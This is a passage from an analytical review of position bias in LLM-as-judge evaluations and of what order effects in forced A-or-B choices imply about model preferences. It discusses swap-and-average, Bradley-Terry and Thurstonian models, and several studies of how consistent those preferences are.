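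Wang and colleagues also used disagreement among the judge's replies to decide which questions to give to people. They chose the 20% (16 questions) on which its results varied most across samples and orders. Accuracy rose to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT. Part of the rise was automatic, because the human majority also supplied the reference answers, so the verdicts on those 16 questions were correct by definition. But the size of the rise implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about nine of the 16. That is a higher error rate than on the full set, as one would expect if unstable verdicts were measurement errors.

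### Changing the prompt

A developer can also put worked examples in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave their judges three, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one in which they tied. On the pairs of near-identical answers, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 63.7%. The longer prompt cost four times as much, and GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. The researchers kept the prompt without examples, noting that high consistency may not mean high accuracy.

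Reasoning before the verdict still helps some newer judges. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 65.2%, while the other four judges gained two points or less. When Soumik combined the analysis with a scoring rubric and the tie rule, Claude reached 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71.0%. GPT-4o gained 0.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost half a point.

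The combination also produced fewer ties than the tie rule alone. Claude's tie rate fell from 32.8% to 12.5% because the fuller prompt led to fewer disagreements between the two orders. This fits the instrument view, because the better procedure left less error to discard.

Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible because, when the two answers were identical, no judge favoured either slot by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But identical answers are an easy case. Order still mattered on ordinary pairs, since otherwise the fuller prompt would have had few disagreements to remove.

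### Training the judge

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) describe the tie rule as a compromise, because it doubles the computation without making the judge itself more reliable. They trained open models on GPT-4's judgments and added a copy of each training example with the answers and their scores swapped, so the model had to learn to pick the same answer in either order.

In a trial with 3,500 examples, training with swapped copies raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4, its teacher, rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. More data and a larger model improved both figures. A judge with 33 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 examples without swapped copies, was 87.9% consistent and agreed with GPT-4 90.1% of the time.

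GPT-4, the teacher, is an imperfect standard, since its verdicts were consistent on only 85.8% of the pairs. Zhu and colleagues also tested their largest finished model on a separate set with human labels. It agreed with those labels on 75.2% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed on 66.5%.

Zheng and colleagues had already found that training on human votes could make a judge more consistent without any special treatment of order. When they trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, its consistency under the standard prompt rose from 15% to 65%. Some of that gain came from the model learning to reply in a usable form, which it had failed to do in almost a quarter of cases before this training.

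### Estimating the error of each judge

Recent statistical models leave the judge alone and correct its verdicts afterwards. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the scores of two chatbots according to one judge, and *b* that judge's slot effect. The logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A is

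- *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *b* when A comes first
- *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> − *b* when A comes second.

Comparing the two orders separates *b* from the gap in scores, as in Gondara and colleagues' calculation. With only one order, a researcher has one equation and two unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove the same point for their parameter *β*. In practice, a judge returns verdicts rather than probabilities, so the estimate needs many pairs.

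Estimating the slot effect *b* doesn't require every pair to appear in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. If we add the log-odds that the first chatbot wins each contest, the chatbots' scores cancel and 3*b* remains. Cai and colleagues show that the slot effect can be recovered whenever the comparisons contain a loop in which the order effects don't cancel.

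The researchers compared a pooled ranking that ignored order with a model that included slot effects, which account for the order of the answers. They used data from a collection of over 410,000 verdicts by 21 judges. In one experiment, they showed five order-sensitive judges almost every pair in the same order, swapping only 5%. The pooled ranking became markedly worse at predicting human votes. The model with slot effects stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

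A judge can also be insensitive to differences in quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a number that multiplies the gap in scores. When the number is large, small differences lead to decisive verdicts, and when it is near zero, the verdicts are close to chance. Engineers calibrate ordinary measuring instruments for the same two faults, a constant offset and a poor response to real differences.

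*CalibraEval* adjusts the probabilities behind a single judge's replies towards an estimate of what an unbiased judge would produce. The method needs no human labels. The adjustment reduced the bias and, *CalibraEval* reports, improved accuracy on average.

Position bias is unusually easy to correct because a researcher can move an answer without changing it. Any difference in the verdict must then come from the move or from chance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that biases tied to an answer's own features lack this advantage. A statistical model may produce a correction for them, but its size comes from the researcher's assumptions, not from a measured property of the judge.

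### Whether the errors belong to the procedure or the model

The best argument for the instrument view is that position bias changes with details, such as the form of the reply, that should not affect a preference for the first answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt switched GPT-3.5 from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT judge changed 82.5% of its results after a swap when it gave scores, but 50% when it named a winner directly.

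People show order effects too. Zheng and colleagues cite research on position bias in human decisions going back to 1984, and Wang and colleagues showed their human annotators the answers in random order. Survey designers also randomise the order of options. When respondents favour the first option on a list, people usually conclude that the list needs shuffling, and few would say that the respondents value an option for being listed first.

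Some of the error must be systematic rather than random, however. Suppose a judge picks answer X with probability *p* in either order, independently each time. Swapping the order then changes the winner with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals on 55.4% of pairs across judges from four families of open models, which is more than this kind of noise can produce.

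The error also differs between judges given the same prompt. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot far more often than GPT-4 did, and asking for scores made GPT-3.5 more consistent but GPT-4 less so. If the prompt alone caused the error, it would affect every judge alike. Zhang and colleagues describe position bias as structural, a product of the model's training and of how it generates its replies. These differences rule out the simplest version of the instrument view, in which the procedure causes the error and the model is a neutral part of it.

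The slot effect *b* can be a real and lasting property of a model without being a preference, just as two pairs of scales from the same factory can have different lasting faults. A verdict that flips when the options are swapped does not show that the model has a preference. Showing that would take further evidence, for example that the model favours the first option in other settings or gives something up to get it.

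A more practical objection is that a consistent judge can still be wrong. MT-Bench verdicts on mathematics were the same in both orders 86% of the time, compared with 36% in the humanities. Yet when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Having it solve the problem first cut the failures to six, and showing it a solution it had produced separately cut them to three. Swapping the order would have missed most of these errors, so under the instrument view, verdicts must be checked against human votes or known answers, not just for consistency.

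That standard creates a harder problem, because Cai and colleagues found that judges can still differ systematically from people after the slot effect is removed. They use a limited number of human votes to correct the remaining scores. For someone who wants to predict human opinion, the remaining difference is one more error to correct. But Cai and colleagues call the same scores "latent LLM preferences", and their model fits equally well whether the difference is called an error or a preference. There is a strong case for treating the slot effect as a mere fault, because swapping the answers' positions changes nothing about the answers themselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to a judge that chooses the same answer in both orders when most people would choose the other.

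## The view that they show a model without stable preferences

On the second view, inconsistent choices are evidence about a model's preferences, and they suggest that it has few or none. The instrument view instead treats an order flip as a measurement fault that has no bearing on what the model prefers. But researchers who study models' preferences use almost the same instrument. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fit a scale of values to a model's A-or-B replies. Anyone who treats such replies as evidence of preferences when they form a neat ranking should also treat them as evidence when they depend on the letter beside the option.

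### Why inconsistency would count against a preference

The argument depends on what a preference is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism, a position it traces to philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A language model could meet this condition, whatever goes on inside it.

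If a model prefers X to Y, we should be able to predict that it will choose X whichever option comes first, even if the question is paraphrased. If the choice changes with these details, the supposed preference explains little, and a rule such as "pick the second option" may predict the model's behaviour better.

Many philosophers reject interpretationism. Someone who thinks preferences are inner states that cause choices could say that the model has a preference that the question fails to reveal. But this explanation gives up the evidence for the preference, since the A-or-B replies were the reason for believing in it.

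Preferences can explain more or less of a model's behaviour, however. The argument therefore depends on how much of that behaviour a ranking can predict, and how much varies with features that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

### Changing the wording

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and invented city names. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and with every wording.

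All five models shared some strong tendencies. They chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, and the name more common among babies born in 2020 65% to 75% of the time. Random rankings of the same items gave figures between 41% and 55%.

Yet all 21 tendencies that the researchers compared across wordings varied by more than chance would allow, and some changed direction. When asked which name it would "put first", for example, the model usually picked the one earlier in the alphabet, which makes sense if the question is read as being about alphabetical order. But "Please identify your preferred option" also produced unusual results, for no obvious reason.

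Even the direction of a model's position bias can vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name shown first 82% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues had found that the same model overwhelmingly chose the second of two news summaries.

In a more troubling case, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from terminal illness, and calculated how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to one life in another. In February 2025, a reader reran their published code with a more explicit question, in which each option also stated that the people in the other option would die.

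| Ratio implied by GPT-4o's choices | Original wording | Explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Every ratio moved towards 1, but none crossed it. The groups stayed in the same order, while most of the apparent difference in value disappeared.

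The reader suspected that the model could have taken the original question as asking which piece of news it would rather hear, not whom it would save. Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their values needn't match. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function (a scale that gives every outcome one value), and said that letting them reason first brought the ratios much closer to 1. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4o has preferences, but it means that a figure like 5.9 applies only to one way of asking the question.

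Wording can have a larger effect when it changes what the model attends to. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose option B in 4.3% of replies to one version and 68.8% to the other.

### Allowing the model to choose neither

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the finding about nationality and changed which replies the model could give. They had GPT-4o rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. They tested every pair among 11 countries, in both orders, and repeated the test three times.

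On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o had to lean towards one country in each pair, and its ratings produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues concluded that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

Position bias alone would not produce the hierarchy. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that chose only by slot would have given every country the same average. Unless the pattern was chance, something about the countries affected the forced ratings. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that it drops when it can call the lives equal, or its training may have taught it to give the egalitarian answer whenever one is available. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also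 doesn't provide a corrected exchange rate, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of one life against another, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives.

GPT-4o's unanimous neutrality is also unusual. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added the option "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons that test for social bias. Models used it, but when they chose an answer, their choices closely matched those they made when forced. The measured bias rose on some sets of questions and fell on others. Declining to answer is different from calling two options equal, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but the second shows that letting models avoid a choice doesn't always remove the pattern found in their forced choices.

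### Asking for a price

If a model had a single scale of values, its answers should also agree when they are amounts of money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some prompts asked for the most a user would pay for an item. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

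Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $500 for room X, which costs $400, and up to $450 for room Y, which costs $300. The user would gain $100 from X and $150 from Y, so Y could cost $50 more before the two offers became equally good. When the model compares the offers directly, it should therefore answer $50. In general, if *U*(x) and *U*(y) are the values of the items and *p* and *q* their prices, the answer should be

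[*U*(y) − *q*] − [*U*(x) − *p*].

A second test checked whether the price change that equalises offers A and B was the sum of the changes from A to a third offer and from that offer to B. In a third test, the researchers gave each item the value that best fitted all the answers together, then checked whether the remaining error was larger than random variation between replies could explain.

They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and divided each model's answers into nine groups. Five models failed the overall test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two columns compare the direct answers with those implied by the separate valuations, as in the example of the two rooms.

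| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Answers disagreed | Answers favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
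| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed fewer tests, probably because its replies varied more, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. Between 6% and 69% of comparisons failed the chain test, depending on the model.

Disagreements about amounts were common but seldom clearly changed which offer ranked higher. As with the reworded questions about lives, the order was more stable than the sizes.

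These prompts describe a user and ask what that user would pay, so the models were estimating someone else's preferences. A person with stable preferences might be equally inconsistent when guessing a stranger's. Ford and colleagues therefore provide good evidence against treating a model's price estimates as readings from one scale, but only indirect evidence about the model's own preferences.

### The comparison with people

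People's choices also depend on how the question is asked. Ford and colleagues note that framing is well known to affect what people say they would pay, and that people sometimes make circular choices, mostly between options they value almost equally. Khan and colleagues chose several of their experimental changes, such as the number of points on a scale and a request for reasons, because these affect human answers too. Few would conclude from this that people have no preferences, so by the same reasoning, sensitivity to wording isn't enough to prove that models have none.

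That defeats the simplest version of the argument, but it doesn't show that models are as stable as people. Ford and colleagues used no human data and propose running their tests on people as a next step. Khan and colleagues did use a human benchmark. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries. The comparison is striking, but it doesn't show how much the same people's answers would move if someone reversed the scale.

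People's preferences also show up outside surveys, in what they buy and what they put up with. Without similar evidence for a model, the comparison with people shows little more than that position bias doesn't by itself rule out stable preferences.

### No preferences, weak preferences or several sets

The claim that models have no preferences at all goes further than the evidence. If it were true, a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices would not help predict the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found stable choices between tasks in 20 models that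 had to perform the tasks they chose. An interpretationist should accept that these patterns of choice count as preferences, at least within the settings tested.

More plausibly, many preferences are weak, and the format easily outweighs them. If so, irrelevant details should decide close choices but not lopsided ones. Pairwise judges mostly behave this way. Even in 2023, GPT-4 seldom changed its verdict when the answers were swapped if one chatbot was much stronger than the other, although ChatGPT still changed about half of its verdicts on the same pairs.

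Choices between outcomes follow a similar pattern to these verdicts about quality. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. This fits what Mazeika and colleagues found, that different models broadly agree to rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt.

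The finer details varied much more between contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked going into debt higher when writing a Reddit post. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it didn't do this for any region in the news, Reddit or no-task contexts.

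This points to the third possibility, that a model has different preferences in different contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare countries on traits such as culture and "vibes", and counted only choices that stayed the same when the order was swapped. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a video script, a shared shift that random instability wouldn't produce. The length of the reply may matter too, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short and long answers.

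Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model can switch between several coherent rankings even when the question stays the same. They gave seven open models repeated forced choices and found that the choices remained inconsistent when the wording and order were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking with random errors.

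But the number of rankings doesn't reliably indicate the number of value systems. On moral dilemmas, the mixture amounted to a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities had more people also took almost five. City populations are matters of fact, so those extra rankings more likely reflect patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing than several value systems.

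The changes between writing tasks are also ambiguous, because Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it infers the user wants. A hired writer might argue one way in a school essay and another way on Reddit without changing their mind.

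## The view that order effects express indifference, and what averaging can hide

Suppose someone likes two cakes equally but has to choose one. They might take the one on the left, then take the left one again after you swap the plates, even though they do like some cakes more than others. On the indifference view, many order flips in language models are like this. The model has preferences, but it values these two options about equally, and the question doesn't allow a tie.

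Mazeika and colleagues defended this view most fully. They used swap-and-average, which developers had used to make chatbot rankings fairer, to measure what models prefer. Their first claim, which is easy to accept, is that a model can have real preferences even if position decides some of its choices. Their second, much stronger claim is that the model uses position to express a tie. If so, the 50% from averaging the two orders is a correct measurement.

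### Measuring preferences in both orders

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models, 18 of them open, to choose between pairs of these outcomes by replying "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, usually collected ten replies to each prompt, and pooled the counts. If a model chose the parrot in nine of ten replies when it came first and seven of ten when it came second, its pooled preference for the parrot was 80%. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used a program that picked the most informative pair to ask about next.

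They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, an outcome's value varies from one choice to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and whichever outcome happens to have the higher value at that moment wins. The probability that x beats y is

Φ[(*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)],

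where Φ turns a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, x wins 92% of the time. If both variances are 1, x wins only 76% of the time, because the values overlap more. If the means are equal, the result is 50% whatever the variances. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, whereas this one also has a number for how erratic the choices about an outcome are.

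A good fit means one ranking, plus some noise, can account for most of the choices. Larger models had better fits and made more decisive choices. Among the largest, the probability that choices among three outcomes formed a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The variety of the outcomes probably helped. Choosing between a parrot and a child's life is easy, for example, and few groups of three would have required fine distinctions.

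Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The values they calculated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. But these correlations cover whole sets of outcomes, so they are weak evidence about any one close pair.

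### "Always pick A"

Even leading models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear favourite after averaging, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They propose that models have learned "always pick A" as a way to express indifference when they have to choose. Picking a letter at random would serve the same purpose.

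In the main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It takes the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. At $3,000 it answers "A" both times, so it takes whichever option comes first. Its preference changes from the car to the cash somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, plausibly near $3,000.

The researchers also fitted their utility model with and without averaging over the two orders, and used it to predict held-out choices. Averaging made the predictions markedly more accurate for many models. They call this "strong evidence that order effects do not negate a model's underlying preferences".

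It is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that the letter expresses indifference. Without averaging, a locked pair is recorded as a firm preference for whichever outcome came first. Averaging removes this error, so predictions should improve whether the model is indifferent, has a habit that overrides its weaker preferences, or hasn't taken the options into account at all. The car example is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4o may prefer the car to $3,000, but too slightly to overcome a habit of answering "A".

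Testing more amounts would help show whether the model is indifferent. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. It presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000, so if it valued the car at exactly $3,000, it should take the $3,500. Choosing the same letter in both orders across a wide range of amounts would rule out strict indifference. That result would fit either a weak preference outweighed by the bias toward the letter or what Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap, in which an agent has no settled view about how two options compare. Their example has only three amounts, so the range could be narrow or thousands of dollars wide.

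### What averaging does to the numbers

Averaging affects the direction and the size of a preference differently. This is easy to see in the model that Cai and colleagues used for judges, where *d* is the advantage of option x over option y and *b* is the bonus for coming first. Both are in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance. The log-odds of choosing x are *d* + *b* when x is first and *d* − *b* when it is second.

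With *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 2, the log-odds are 2.5 and −1.5. The model chooses x 92% of the time when x is first and 18% when x is second, for an average of 55%. Without the bonus, it would choose x 62% of the time. The table gives this case and some others.

| Advantage of x (*d*) | First-slot bonus (*b*) | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Average | Without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
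| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 62% |
| 3 | 2 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 95% |

If the model is indifferent, the average over the two orders is 50% however large the position bonus. If it has a preference, the bonus pulls the average toward 50% but never past it. A bonus of 4 in log-odds shrinks a 62% preference to 51%, which twenty replies could not distinguish from a tie.

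Averaging shrinks preferences by an amount that depends on the bonus, so it distorts comparisons between pairs if their bonuses differ. An advantage of 1 with a bonus of 4 averages to 52%, while an advantage of 0.5 with no bonus stays at 62%, so the weaker preference looks stronger. This is a greater problem for exchange rates between lives than for a simple ranking, because exchange rates depend on the size of the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues pooled counts from the two orders, which amounts to averaging probabilities, so their results may be distorted in this way.

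Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem. The mean of 2.5 and −1.5 is 0.5, which converts back to the correct 62%. But this method requires good estimates of the probabilities behind the replies. If a model answers "A" ten times out of ten, the observed odds are infinite and the calculation fails.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, could use log-odds because they read the scores for each letter directly from seven open models. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For each pair, the researchers took half the difference between the scores in the two orders, which cancels the bonus. A simple formula based on return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected scores on their main set of pairs, and 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random.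 Much of what remained after the correction was therefore a systematic response to the portfolios.

Both ways of averaging assume that the bonus doesn't depend on which option receives it. Suppose instead that the model prefers y by 0.5, and that coming first is worth 3 to x but only 1 to y. The log-odds of choosing x are then −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 when it is first and −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 when it is second. These are the same log-odds as before, so the replies would be identical even though the model now prefers y. The two orders provide only two measurements, which aren't enough to determine the preference and both bonuses.

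Buchanan and Foster found that the bonus varied between pairs. For Qwen 3 8B, it favoured the first portfolio on average in their main set and the second in ten randomly drawn sets, so a bonus measured on one set of questions may be wrong for another. This variation doesn't affect the log-odds method as long as both options in a pair receive the same bonus, but an ordinary swap can't check that condition.

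### A price for the favoured slot

The reader who reran the GPT-4o comparisons between groups of lives suggested an alternative to averaging, which is to treat an outcome's slot as part of the outcome. "Ten Americans are saved, listed as option A" and "ten Americans are saved, listed as option B" would then each have their own value. The difference would measure the value of the slot, just as the original study measured the value of one group's lives in terms of another's. Because the favoured slot can change from question to question, the reader thought it might be better to identify it separately for each comparison.

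Mazeika replied that he didn't understand the proposal and asked for more detail. He also pointed to the indifference argument and said people might always pick "A" too if they valued two outcomes equally. The reader explained the idea but doubted it was a good one, and said the argument about neutrality made sense.

The proposal deserved more credit than either of them gave it. Putting a price on the favoured slot would show how strong a preference it can override, which the car example leaves open. If the slot were worth $50 to GPT-4o, the model would lock only when the options were nearly equal, and averaging would do little harm. If it were worth $3,000, averaging would hide preferences that most people would call substantial.

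Buchanan and Foster come close to measuring this. They sorted pairs of portfolios into three kinds and counted how often each of the seven open models chose the same slot in both orders. The table also shows the models' average preference strength, in log-odds, after correcting for position.

| Pair of portfolios | Decided by the slot | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
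| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| The fitted formula values them equally | 42% | 1.8 |

In 1,260 comparisons, the slot never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It mattered most when the portfolios were close, as the indifference view predicts. But a moderate bias that didn't express indifference would produce the same pattern, because it too would change only close choices.

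The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the view that a lock is a tie. The formula assigned equal value to these portfolios, yet the models chose by content in 58% of cases, and a strength of 1.8 corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1. Either the formula was too crude to find the real ties, or the models didn't treat predicted ties as ties. The share decided by the slot ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

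Buchanan and Foster ran a cleaner test by offering identical portfolios to twelve models, including several proprietary ones. Nine of them, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave on average more than 95% of their choices or probability to one letter. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B came much closer to an even split. Most of the models therefore respond to a guaranteed tie with a fixed letter, so the behaviour that Mazeika and colleagues describe is real and common. But when *d* is zero, only the bonus is left to determine the choice, so even a very small one is enough. Identical options therefore can't show whether the letter expresses a tie or is just the result of the bonus when there is no preference to outweigh it.

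### When a locked model looks neutral

Averaging across both orders makes a model that always answers "B" look perfectly balanced. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) argue that researchers can't interpret an average near 50% until they have ruled this out. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, mainly conflicts between values in which no rule required either answer. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order.

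The researchers measured how far each model's average choices were from 50%, on a scale from 0 (evenly split on every dilemma) to 1 (always the same option). They also counted the dilemmas on which most replies gave the same letter in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 replies across both orders, so each option won half the time. A model torn between the options could have had the same average. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, choosing the same option 93% of the time.

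The three models with the lowest scores were also locked on the most dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and was locked on all 18, Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and was locked on 11, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 and was locked on nine. Across the nine models, the correlation between the score and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this correlation is largely structural. A locked dilemma has an average near 50% and adds almost nothing to the score, so a model locked on 60% of dilemmas can hardly score above 0.4. The correlation would be strongly negative whatever caused the locks.

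Some locks are also due to chance. If a model picked a letter at random for every reply, the same letter would win a majority in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, or six of the 18. The figure is below half because even splits don't count as locked. DeepSeek and Opus were well above that level, but Sonnet's nine locks could be due to chance.

The best evidence comes from running the same models in other settings. Won and colleagues first used Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, and DeepSeek through a program that left it little room to reason. They then sent the questions directly to the models without reasoning, and finally let the models reason before answering. DeepSeek returned no usable answers in the second setting.

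| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct access | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Dilemmas locked | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Distance from an even split | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Dilemmas locked | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Distance from an even split | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Dilemmas locked | 100% | – | 22% |
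| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Distance from an even split | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

If every lock expressed indifference, DeepSeek would have been indifferent on all 18 dilemmas in one program and on no more than four in another. A model's preferences can vary with context, but a much more likely explanation is that DeepSeek, which is designed to reason before answering, wasn't weighing the options when it had no room to reason. Fitting a utility model to its averaged replies from the first program would have produced 18 ties.

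Won and colleagues don't claim that the last column contains the models' true preferences. The role of reasoning is also unclear. With reasoning off, Opus's score rose when the researchers stopped using the subscribers' program. It rose no further when they allowed reasoning, but Opus then reasoned in only 127 of 720 replies. Buchanan and Foster found that asking four small models to explain their choice before making it increased the slot bonus, and for Qwen 3 8B the bonus also changed direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two equal portfolios rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The weight the four models gave to return and risk also rose, but by less.

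A model can also answer with a letter when it would otherwise object to the question. With direct access, Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 replies, sometimes explaining that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. It never refused in the subscribers' program, and the refusals under direct access also disappeared when Won and colleagues added general instructions of the kind developers give to AI agents. Some letters may therefore come from a model that would decline to answer if its instructions allowed it, which is different from valuing the options equally.

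The researchers' own software briefly made one dilemma appear locked in this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies to that dilemma, but the software counted any stray "A" or "B" in the text as a choice. Under a stricter rule, the dilemma no longer appeared locked.

If two models clearly favour opposite options, position lock can't explain the disagreement, because a locked model averages near 50%. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only when both models were more than ten percentage points from an even split. By that standard, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 favoured opposite options on ten of the 18 dilemmas.

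They recommend that researchers report the share of locked questions beside every average and look separately at the questions where the model responded to content. Opus, which seemed noncommittal overall, scored 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas, and Sonnet scored 0.87 on its nine. These scores are probably higher than the models would reach on all 18 dilemmas, since a strong preference makes a lock less likely.

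Swapping the order of the options reveals whether a model is locked onto one position, but averaging the results hides it. A researcher who keeps the results for each order can easily tell a model that always answers "B" from one that picks at random. They still can't tell from these results whether the locked model values the options equally or has ignored them.

### Does a tie option absorb the flips?

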